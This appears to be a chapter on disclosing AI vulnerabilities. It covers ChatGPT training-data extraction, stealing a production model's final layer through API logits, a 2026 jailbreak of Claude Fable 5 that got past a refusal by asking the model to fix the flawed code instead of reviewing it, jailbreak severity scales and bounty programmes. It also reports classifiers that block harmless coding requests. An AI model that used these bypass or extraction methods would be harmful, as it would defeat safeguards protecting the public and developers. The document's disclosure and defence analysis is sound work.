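The team's blog post, *extracting training data from chatgpt*, gives the dates. Milad Nasr noticed the odd behaviour on 11 July 2023, while working on something else. The team didn't understand what they had found until 31 July, when they matched the output against a public dataset. They sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later.

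Other people had found the same trick by early August, before OpenAI received the draft, and at least one of them posted about it on Twitter. None of them realised that the strange text was training data. So the embargo kept that fact secret, but anyone could already read how to produce the text.

The researchers left very little out of the paper, which includes the method, a complete transcript and the 100 longest passages. They thought this was safe because OpenAI had had 90 days' notice and the attack hadn't worked on any other commercial model they tried. OpenAI worked with them on a fix, and by January 2024 it was filtering out requests in the published form, according to notes that Dropbox released with its own test code.

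### Copying the last layer of a commercial model

The other attack targeted the model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that a paying customer could copy one layer of these parameters by asking ordinary questions through the public interface.

The attack relies on some simple linear algebra. Before a model picks the next token, it condenses the text so far into a list of h numbers. It then multiplies this list by a large table, W, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary:

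**scores = W × (list of h numbers)**

If the vocabulary has l tokens, W has l rows and h columns. The width h is much smaller than l. Models in the open LLaMA family, for example, have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and widths between 4,096 and 8,192.

This means the scores can't vary freely. In a toy model with three tokens and a width of two, each set of scores is a point in three-dimensional space, but all the points lie on one plane, which anybody can see by plotting enough of them. In a real model, once an outsider has collected h independent sets of scores, every further set is a combination of the earlier ones, so counting the independent sets reveals h. When Carlini and colleagues tried this on Pythia, an open model with a width of 2,048, the count stopped rising at that number, give or take one.

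An attacker can also recover W from the same scores, up to an unknown h × h transformation. Carlini and colleagues proved that no one can recover W exactly from the scores alone.

No commercial service gave customers the full list of scores. But Google's and OpenAI's interfaces had one optional feature that reported probabilities for the likeliest tokens and another that let customers push chosen tokens up or down. By combining the two over many requests, a customer could work out the rest of the list. Carlini and colleagues tried the attack on five OpenAI models:

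| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of copying the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The stolen layer is a small part of a model. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to steal the layers behind it, and no immediate practical consequences of knowing this one. They thought the attack mattered because nobody had previously stolen any precise information about a deployed model of this type.

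They were much more guarded than the ChatGPT team had been. They got OpenAI's permission before attacking its models, and OpenAI confirmed that the widths they found were right. They published the widths of the three older models, which OpenAI had since retired, and withheld the two for GPT-3.5 at OpenAI's request. To protect the GPT-3.5 parameters, they never tried to copy that layer at all, and they deleted the data they had collected. (This had a small cost. When they later thought of a way to detect another design detail, they could no longer test it on GPT-3.5.)

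The researchers had known the basic method since 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realised that it would work on commercial interfaces. According to their blog post, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), they built the attack in November and notified the affected companies in December. Google changed its interface after the 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. The paper, which has the same title as the blog post, came out on 11 March.

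That same month, a University of Southern California team that had discovered the weakness independently published a good estimate of the number OpenAI had asked Carlini's team to withhold. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096 and the cost of such an attack at under $1,000. OpenAI's agreement with Carlini's team couldn't bind the USC team, so it kept only the official confirmation secret.

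### Changing the interface and blocking a trick

Google and OpenAI responded to the layer-copying attack by limiting how customers could use the two features together. The attack is about ten times cheaper with both, so the change made it more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic's models were never vulnerable because its interface had never let customers adjust the scores.

Neither company had to change its models. The scores still lie in a narrow space, but an attacker must see them to exploit that, and the company decides how much of the scores to return. Restricting the scores therefore works however an attacker words the request.

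OpenAI had no equivalent option for the memorised text, because it comes out in ordinary answers, which a chatbot has to return. OpenAI could filter out the published request, but *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* points out that this stops an exploit without fixing the vulnerability. The paper compares it to a firewall that protects a badly written database program by rejecting one well-known malicious command. An attacker can get the same result with a different command. The filter did not change ChatGPT's vulnerability, which was that it had memorised a great deal of text and that some requests could make it stop behaving like a chatbot.

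Removing the memorised text would probably mean training a new model, and it isn't clear how much that would help. Nasr and colleagues found that removing duplicate documents from the training data, a standard precaution, only slightly reduced the total amount of text they could extract from the Pythia models.

The value of an embargo depends on what the maker can finish before it ends, so it achieves less when the maker can only block a particular attack. Google and OpenAI had time to change their interfaces, so the layer-copying attack was already much harder to carry out when people read about it on 11 March. OpenAI also had time to build a filter against the repetitive request. But readers of the ChatGPT paper also learned that the model contained memorised text and roughly what sort of request would release it, and both remained true after the filter went in. In the exposure formula,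 the time to a fix might be a few weeks for the filter, but for the memorised text it is as long as the model stays in service. A longer embargo would have helped only if OpenAI had used the extra months to replace the model.

### Whether the fixes held

Two Dropbox engineers soon got around OpenAI's filter, which caught the published form of the request but let close variants through. In January 2024 they told OpenAI that they had found a new version of the attack that worked on GPT-4 as well as GPT-3.5. In *Bye Bye Bye*, Breitenbach and Wood (2024) reported that OpenAI had confirmed and patched the problem. They also warned that the attacks would transfer to other companies' models, whereas the original researchers had believed that their attack was specific to one model.

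They soon found another extraction method themselves. OpenAI lets customers fine-tune its models, which means training them further on the customer's own examples. Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, used this service to undo the chatbot training. The share of outputs containing memorised text rose from 0.3% to about 24% for GPT-3.5, and from 1% to about 20% for GPT-4. They expected this attack to be harder to patch without significant changes to the fine-tuning service. They also got much better results when they trained GPT-3.5 on passages recovered with the 2023 attack than on ordinary documents, so blocking that attack couldn't remove the advantage they had already gained from its output.

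Google has made more progress on the underlying weakness. Its technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes testing the 2023 attack on its own models. The attack still made the Gemini 2.5 models abandon the task about 59% of the time, but the rate of memorised text in what followed was only about 0.2%. Google also found that its recent models memorised significantly less than all their predecessors, and it saw no personal information in the memorised outputs.

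But an average rate can hide much higher rates for particular texts. Researchers have since recovered about 77% of the first Harry Potter novel from Gemini 2.5 Pro, almost word for word and without a jailbreak, and about 70% from Grok 3. A jailbroken Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced entire books. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after about 4%.

Results were similar in late 2025 for open models with chatbot training. *Retracing the Past* (2025) found that older attacks recovered exact passages in less than 2% of attempts, while a new method succeeded in 2.8% to 6%. When the security company Palo Alto Networks tested a range of chatbot products, most resisted the old attack, but one was still vulnerable.

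The layer-copying attack has received less follow-up. Carlini and colleagues had already described slower versions that need only the feature for adjusting scores. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, a student thesis at the University of Twente, Mitka (2024) developed a new algorithm that also uses only that feature. Restricting the combination of features therefore leaves the attack possible, as Carlini and colleagues had said it would, but makes it more expensive.

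### The argument over publishing

Carlini and colleagues defended publication by arguing that the weakness exists whether or not anybody reports it. They said the attack was simple enough that malicious actors would probably discover it too, and that documenting it early would help secure future systems. The independent discovery in California supports their argument, as do the people who stumbled on the ChatGPT trick within a month of Nasr. Like the earlier figures on software bugs, these cases include only the discoverers who spoke up.

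Nasr and colleagues wanted to warn people not to train and deploy language models for privacy-sensitive uses without extreme safeguards. That is a good reason to publish the result, since nobody could identify every hospital or bank that might train a chatbot on its records. It is a weaker reason to publish the method, because a hospital can heed the warning without it. But the trick was already on Twitter, so leaving the method out would have hidden little.

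Publication can teach imitators, as Culp complained about software flaws in 2001, and here it did. Breitenbach and Wood built on the ChatGPT paper, and Mitka built on the layer-copying one. All three were doing legitimate research, and the Dropbox engineers' work led to another patch. But someone with worse intentions could have found the same variants in the same two months without reporting them.

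The objection is stronger for the ChatGPT attack, because it exposed people whose contact details happened to be in the training data, rather than OpenAI or its customers, and those people had no patch to install. But the researchers could confirm only passages that were already on the public web, so anyone with a search engine could have found most of what they showed had leaked. Leaking private or licensed text would be more serious, and outsiders have no good way to measure how much of it a model has memorised.

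Publication doesn't guarantee that makers will act, either. Google had several of the ChatGPT paper's authors on its staff and released its Gemini models after the paper came out, but Nasr and colleagues found that these models also emitted training data in rare cases. They spent $113 running the attack on Gemini 1.5 Pro and recovered text from 23 training documents.

Finlayson and colleagues urged providers to consider leaving the leak of scores open, because the scores act as a kind of signature for a model. Customers can use them to check whether a company has quietly altered the model they are paying for, or is passing off somebody else's as its own. Google and OpenAI restricted access to the scores, which made their models harder to copy but also harder for outsiders to check.

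## The Fable 5 jailbreak of June 2026

OpenAI had about three months to respond to each of those attacks before the public read about it. In June 2026 researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, a new Anthropic model, and Amazon told both Anthropic and the US government. Three days after the model's release, the government issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw it for all customers.

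### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic's Mythos models are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company had therefore offered them only to selected organisations, which used them to repair their own systems under a programme called Project Glasswing. On 9 June it released Mythos 5 to a small group of Glasswing partners and Fable 5 to the general public. The two share one underlying model, but Fable 5 came with much stronger safeguards, including safety classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity requests.

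Anthropic had notified US officials of the release several times beforehand and they hadn't objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The US government was also among the testers who had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them had found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of forbidden requests.

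Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already poor. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes a long quarrel over military use of Anthropic's models, which ended with the administration ordering federal agencies to stop using them. More recently, officials had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications firm, of having ties to China. The National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

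Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and was an early Glasswing partner. Within two days of Fable 5's release, Amazon researchers had got past its safeguards and obtained information that could help with a cyberattack. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, although *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) found it unclear exactly when it did so or why it had run the tests. The tests may have been a response to a government request for feedback on the model, which Politico reported and The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic's Fable 5* repeated.

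On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to raise it with the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day, and added that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

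An official and a source at Anthropic gave conflicting accounts of Friday 12 June. The official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. The source said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and offered no further details. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in calls with senior officials that the jailbreak was narrow, but did not change their minds.

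At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, whose department runs export controls. Anthropic now needed government approval before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. US rules treat giving a technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

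Anthropic first told the public the reason in a statement that night. It didn't name Amazon, but it said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws in it. On Saturday the Wall Street Journal identified Amazon's researchers as the source, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026). By Monday an outside expert had published the wording of the key request. The jailbreak had become public within three days, through people who thought it harmless. The government's reasons came out mainly through unnamed officials.

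Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington over the weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had stalled. On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

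Amazon had good reason to tell the government, which has a duty to judge such risks. It notified Anthropic and also made a restricted disclosure to officials, and either choice was reasonable. But there was no agreed period in which Anthropic and the officials could examine the same evidence. Anthropic said that the government had given it only "verbal evidence", and that it had reviewed a report it believed was the basis of the order. A company can't fix a weakness, or show that it is minor, if it has to guess which weakness the government means.

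### How serious the jailbreak was

The administration said that the jailbreak had come from a "highly credible trusted partner", according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. A senior official blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness", according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it as isolated. Another official said that only Anthropic was affected because no other company's model had reached the level of Mythos.

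The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) lists concerns about unauthorised Chinese access among the reported causes. The NSA had also wanted controls before Amazon's researchers found anything.

Anthropic replied that the flaws Fable 5 had found were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It warned that if every developer had to withdraw a model over one narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 had all identified the same vulnerabilities when tested on the same material. It also disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the first statement had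 not mentioned. All eight other models that Anthropic tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

Anthropic had shown Amazon's paper to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for disclosing vulnerabilities. Moussouris described the researchers' method in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. They used open-source programs with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review this code for security problems but complied when asked to fix it. The researchers then turned its answers into scripts for testing the patches, which took several manual steps.

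Moussouris considered this the most valuable thing an AI model can do for defenders and denied that it bypassed any safeguard. The second claim is harder to accept, because Fable 5 had refused one request and then done much the same work under another description, and Anthropic itself calls the technique a bypass. Kahn points out that a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the method to search other people's programs for flaws. The test scripts are useful to defenders but can also show an attacker how to begin, like the demonstration code that Schneier defended in 2001.

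Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, organised an open letter in which about 100 security professionals called on the government to lift the controls. The signers argued that Fable 5 was good at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely good, and that taking it away would hurt defenders while Chinese models were improving fast. Moussouris cited a precedent from 2013, when an international agreement on controlling "intrusion software" was worded so broadly that it accidentally covered the reporting of vulnerabilities. Moussouris then spent years helping to negotiate exemptions.

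The signers were well placed to judge how common Fable 5's abilities were, but they hadn't seen Amazon's evidence. Moussouris believed that no other outside expert had read the paper. So the public debate relied heavily on one reader, whom Anthropic had chosen, though Willison (2026) quotes Moussouris telling The Atlantic that the company wasn't paying for the review. The choice didn't help Anthropic with the White House either. Kahn reported that an unnamed source had told Axios the administration saw Moussouris as a "radical Democrat".

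Still, the evidence supports Anthropic on the technical question. Anthropic ran the comparison itself, but it named the models, and anyone with Amazon's paper could repeat the test. Anthropic also reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's own testing office, had examined the safeguards in place before and after the incident and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the original safeguards were that strong, the jailbreak alone hardly justified an emergency order.

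The officials' complaint about Anthropic's conduct is harder to assess. Anthropic may have been right about the severity and still not have taken the warning seriously enough. It published the full comparison 18 days after the order, and no one could reasonably have expected it in 90 minutes. But a company that releases a model it says would be exceptionally dangerous without safeguards should expect officials to worry when somebody gets past those safeguards.

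### The new classifier and its price

To get Fable 5 back on the market, Anthropic trained another safety classifier, which blocks the technique from Amazon's report over 99% of the time. The company says that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

However, the classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably innocent, as a "safety margin" around the dangerous ones, and it had already made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. According to the open letter, the result was a joke among security professionals on launch day. In Anthropic's terms, the Amazon technique was a minor jailbreak, because it unlocked requests in the margin but not the harmful ones.

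Anthropic hasn't said how many more harmless requests the new classifier blocks, but even a small increase matters. Suppose, for illustration, that Fable 5 receives a million coding requests a day, and 100 of them come from attackers using Amazon's technique. If the classifier stops 99 of those attacks but also blocks an extra 0.5% of harmless requests, it wrongly blocks about 5,000 more requests a day, or roughly 50 for each attack it stops.

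The security benefit is probably small in this case. When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration, so the attacker may get the same help anyway. The classifier would be more useful against a variant that drew out something only Fable 5 could do, but the 99% figure covers only the technique in the report.

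Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse for defenders. Anthropic did block it, so the first half of the prediction was too strong, but the extra false alarms support the second. In its next post, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into four categories, from prohibited to benign, and put fixing simple or already known vulnerabilities in the benign one. So when the new classifier blocks a programmer who wants to repair a known flaw, it blocks work that Anthropic means to allow.

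Publishing these categories was also a disclosure decision. Attackers can learn from the list which requests Anthropic is trying hardest to stop. Security teams can learn what the model should do for them, and outsiders can check its behaviour against the list. Attackers can easily find out what the model refuses by trying it, as Swire's argument about repeated attempts would suggest, so the company probably revealed little to them.

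According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, the government wanted more than a patch for one technique and insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. That month Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards institute NIST, published a proof that no finite set of safeguards can stop every adversarial prompt, as Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* explains. If any jailbreak were grounds for withdrawal, every model would therefore have to be withdrawn, so officials need some way to tell which jailbreaks matter.

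### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Anthropic had the same thought, and in its posts after the episode it proposed a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The levels run from CJS-0 (none, or "informational") through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria:

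- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of an expert, or that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works for. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little skill and effort an attacker who already knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
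- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

If a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, the assessors rate it CJS-0 and stop there, whatever its other qualities. Otherwise they add up the four scores to get a provisional level, which they can raise but not lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak has revealed one exceptionally dangerous flaw, if it is more dangerous when combined with other open findings, or if no fix is likely soon.

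Amazon's technique would be CJS-0 based on Anthropic's test results, since weaker models could do everything it unlocked. An assessor who saw even a small capability gain might rate it much higher, because it worked on several vulnerabilities and the key request was so ordinary that many programmers would type it without knowing it was a jailbreak. Only the manual steps Moussouris described would lower the score. The scale wouldn't have settled the argument in June, but it would have narrowed it to one testable question, whether other available models could do the same thing.

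The answer to that question changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a logging tool used by many programs, which became public in December 2021. In two imagined cases from that month, a jailbroken model finds the flaw when no other tool can, and the jailbreak counts as severe. In a third case, a jailbroken present-day model finds the same flaw, but every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

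The score falls as people learn about the software flaw or get other tools that can find it, but it rises as people learn about the jailbreak. A technique that is already public gets the maximum score for discoverability, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero, so a researcher can make a jailbreak more severe by publishing it. Officials who see a low score also need to know whether it depends on secrecy, since it could rise suddenly after a leak or a second discovery like the one in California that overtook OpenAI's agreement with Carlini's team.

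CNAS had published its own four criteria on 26 June, four days before Anthropic outlined its proposal. The two overlap a good deal:

| What assessors judge | Anthropic's draft | CNAS's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous the result is | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request it works for | Breadth, within cybersecurity | Universality, within one field or across several |
| How many people can get the technique | Discoverability | Diffusion |
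| How much work an attack takes | Ease of weaponization | No separate criterion |
| How long an interaction it works for | No separate criterion | Depth |

CNAS's depth criterion is a useful addition because it distinguishes a jailbreak that works for a single answer from one that works through a whole conversation, or through a long task the model carries out on its own. An attacker who can get only one forbidden answer is in a much weaker position than one who can set a jailbroken model to work for hours. CNAS's diffusion criterion separates publishing a technique from publishing a working prompt, a distinction close to the one Culp wanted software researchers to draw in 2001.

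### Acting on a score without publishing the exploit

Officials can use a severity score to judge how urgently to act on a jailbreak, and the score doesn't reveal the prompt to attackers. Software security already uses such scores. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which Anthropic cites as a model, rates flaws from 0 to 10. A legislator could learn that a jailbreak was rated CJS-3, and a hospital could stop using the affected model, without either seeing the prompt. Attackers can infer from a high score that there is a weakness worth looking for, but a description of the weakness, such as "the recogniser misses vehicles in snow", would help them far more.

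Buyers would need more than the score. Resilient Cyber's article compares a jailbroken customer service chatbot with a jailbroken model that can act on a company's live systems. The same technique might receive the same score in both cases, but the possible damage is very different. The article draws this lesson from CVSS, which leaves out whether attackers are using a flaw or can reach the affected machine. For much the same reason, the US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped basing its repair deadlines for federal agencies on CVSS.

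People who haven't seen the exploit also have to trust whoever calculated the score, and in June neither side would have accepted the other's figure. Developers have the most expertise and can test a jailbreak fastest, but they have an interest in a low score. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* draws on Gleave's experience at FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers. Gleave reports that developers listen but dispute the severity of findings, set their own timetables for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act.

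CNAS proposes that two government bodies, CAISI and the NSA, handle new jailbreaks. They would receive each jailbreak, reproduce it and its variants, test them on models from across the industry, rate the risk and authorise any public disclosure. Depending on the rating, the response could range from patching one technique to checking users' identities or cutting off public access. Testing jailbreaks on other companies' models is the most important step, because it would have answered the main question in the Fable 5 dispute before anyone had to decide whether to withdraw the model.

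But both agencies had a stake in that dispute. CAISI belongs to the department that issued the order, and the NSA had been lobbying for one. CNAS's plan would also let them decide what the public hears about jailbreaks, including ones that the government had handled badly. Resilient Cyber's article prefers an independent industry body such as OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software risks, which is developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities in general. (Its author is a founding member of that project, as the article acknowledges.)

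It might be better for CAISI to reproduce the jailbreak and an outside body to check the score, with both able to see the exploit under an embargo. They could then publish the score on each criterion and the models they used for comparison. This would be fairly safe because naming the models gives attackers little if many can do the same thing, as when Anthropic named eight. If no other model can, the capability gain is high, but there are no alternatives to reveal.

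Anthropic has promised to notify the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards for independent testing. It has also opened a programme for researchers to report cyber jailbreaks, and says it will begin countermeasures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind. These commitments make restricted disclosure more orderly, but they don't include a promise to tell customers or the public about serious jailbreaks.

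Buyers and other outsiders can compare the safeguards on different models without seeing individual jailbreaks. In July FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards on Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the jailbreak attempts, but breaking those on either Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5 cost less than $300, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). FAR.AI tested the repaired Fable 5, so the results can't show how the June version would have done, but they are more independent than anything either side produced during the dispute.

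By November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading AI developers, had proposed its own rating system, also in the style of CVSS. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which are close to three of the four criteria in Anthropic's draft. The Forum's members had already agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks (Frontier Model Forum, *FMF Information-Sharing*), and a common scale would help them compare what they find. It would do less to persuade a government that thinks a developer is playing down its own jailbreak, because developers would still maintain the scale.

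## How outside researchers can report a jailbreak

Amazon could take its jailbreak straight to Anthropic and the treasury secretary, but most people who find jailbreaks have no such contacts. For example, an independent researcher in late 2026 might find a universal jailbreak for Claude. It gets detailed answers about biological weapons and help with hacking, and it seems to work on another company's model too. The researcher would like every affected company to block it, and to publish an account afterwards.

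### The routes open to one researcher

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak. Researchers apply through HackerOne, a platform that runs such programmes for many companies. Anthropic gives successful applicants free access to a test copy of its latest model, along with a set of harmful biological questions that the jailbreak must get the model to answer. The company grades the answers for detail and accuracy using an internal rubric, and pays on a sliding scale at its sole discretion.

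Participants have to sign a confidentiality agreement. They can tell people that the programme exists and that they are in it. They need Anthropic's consent to discuss the questions or the classifiers, or to reveal the jailbreak, even after Anthropic has fixed it. Anthropic may publish whatever they submit.

OpenAI has a similar programme. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned a temporary bounty for biological jailbreaks into a permanent private one and doubled the reward to $50,000. The temporary version, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, asked for one prompt that would get answers to five questions in a fresh chat without triggering moderation. Its confidentiality agreement covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications, and applicants to the permanent programme must sign an agreement too. (OpenAI values some ordinary security bugs more highly. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises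 top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reported the new maximum for exceptional critical findings.)

The public may still get totals. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reported that 339 people took part in one earlier contest, with more than 300,000 chat interactions in total. Four teams shared $55,000, and one of them had passed every level with a universal jailbreak. An overseer can learn from these figures that the safeguards could be beaten and that very few people managed it, without attackers getting anything to copy.

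After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic opened a separate HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks of that model. It pays nothing, but its terms are much looser. Gleave and Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety programme MATS, report that anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement. Researchers can tell other affected companies, and can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic.

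Our researcher could report the hacking half of the jailbreak there. But the same text also unlocks the biological answers, so publishing the hacking half would also publish the biological half. Anthropic's two sets of rules work for jailbreaks that stay within one subject, but a universal jailbreak, by definition, may cover several.

The researcher could also write to the company. By January 2026 Anthropic had a public form for reporting universal jailbreaks involving biological threats. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* introduces the form without mentioning a reward or a confidentiality agreement. So Barton-Cooper and Gleave slightly overstate the problem when they claim that a researcher outside the bounty has nowhere safe to send such a jailbreak. But the form comes with no stated terms for publication, so the researcher has to guess what they are.

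Anthropic's bounty for ordinary security bugs excludes jailbreaks but gives an email address for reporting them. Under that bounty's general rules, Anthropic asks researchers to stay silent until it gives written permission to speak, but promises never to stop them from reporting similar flaws to other organisations. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* also encourages them to send each affected company a separate report. That is sensible for software, but participants in the biological bounty sign an agreement to do the opposite.

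Emailing the developer may achieve nothing. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak to the safety address of xAI (now SpaceXAI), the maker of Grok. The email included screenshots of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, with the dangerous parts redacted. Barton-Cooper received only an automated response.

A coordinating body such as CERT/CC can contact several developers at once and publish an advisory after the jailbreak is fixed, but it can't force any of them to respond.

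That leaves social media, where the researcher can publish everything immediately, but attackers can read it as soon as the developers can. Even then the public may not learn much. Soon after Fable 5's release, a researcher published a claimed jailbreak, and Anthropic denied that the technique had defeated the model's safety systems. When Daily Security Review published *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5*, neither side had fully disclosed the technical details, so readers couldn't tell who was right.

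| Route | What the researcher may publish | Whether other developers may be told |
|---|---|---|
| Paid biological bounty | Nothing about the jailbreak without the company's consent | Unclear at best without consent |
| Anthropic's cyber programme | The findings, once both sides agree the timing | Yes |
| Email or public form | Often unclear | Often unclear |
| CERT/CC | An account after an embargo | Yes, and CERT/CC can contact them |
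| Social media | Anything | They find out when attackers do |

A researcher who wants to be paid and to protect other companies' users might warn those companies before signing anything. But Anthropic pays only for "novel" jailbreaks, and it's unclear from its rules whether one that a competitor has already seen would qualify.

### What AI vendors accept

Most AI companies offer fewer options than Anthropic. For *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, three researchers at the University of Edinburgh looked for the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors in product lists from the market research firm Gartner. They checked the vendors' websites, the main bug bounty platforms and search engines, and found no reporting channel for 96 vendors (36%). Another 40% paid for reports, 16% accepted them without paying, and the rest offered little more than an email address.

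The researchers then searched the 168 policies they had found for terms related to AI. Only 48 vendors, 18% of the whole sample, mentioned AI risks. The researchers split the relevant text into 422 passages and sorted these by theme. To check reliability, two of them independently sorted the same 100 passages, and they agreed closely. The researchers also used archived copies to follow changes in the policies up to August 2025.

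They grouped the vendors into three profiles. The 46 "proactive" vendors say which AI problems to report and where. The 115 "silent" vendors take security reports but have not updated their policies for AI, so a researcher has to send an AI report to find out whether they will accept it. The 103 "restrictive" vendors are the 96 with no reporting channel and seven that refuse AI reports outright.

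For our researcher, the 36% figure is less worrying than it looks. It counts every vendor equally, and 68% of the vendors of data science platforms had no channel, compared with only 8% of the companies that provide models. The model providers are the ones that can block a jailbreak. A more telling result is that eleven policies mentioned jailbreaks and only three accepted them, while nine out of ten accepted reports of model extraction, the kind of copying that Carlini's team did. The Edinburgh researchers suggest that vendors care about extraction because their own intellectual property is at risk. (They could study only public documents, so private programmes are missing, as is everything that opened in 2026.)

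When turning AI reports away, eight vendors asked for more evidence of harm, seven said the model was expected to behave that way, and five pointed out that the results couldn't be reproduced reliably. OpenAI argued that model problems "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". The public safety bounty that OpenAI (2026) launched in March still excludes jailbreaks, though it may pay case by case for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a discrete remedy.

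Google added that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. In ordinary software that is a good reason to reject a report, because a bug that lets people damage only their own account isn't much of a threat. That reason makes less sense for a jailbreak that produces weapons advice, since the people in danger are outside the session.

### Confidentiality agreements and self-graded severity

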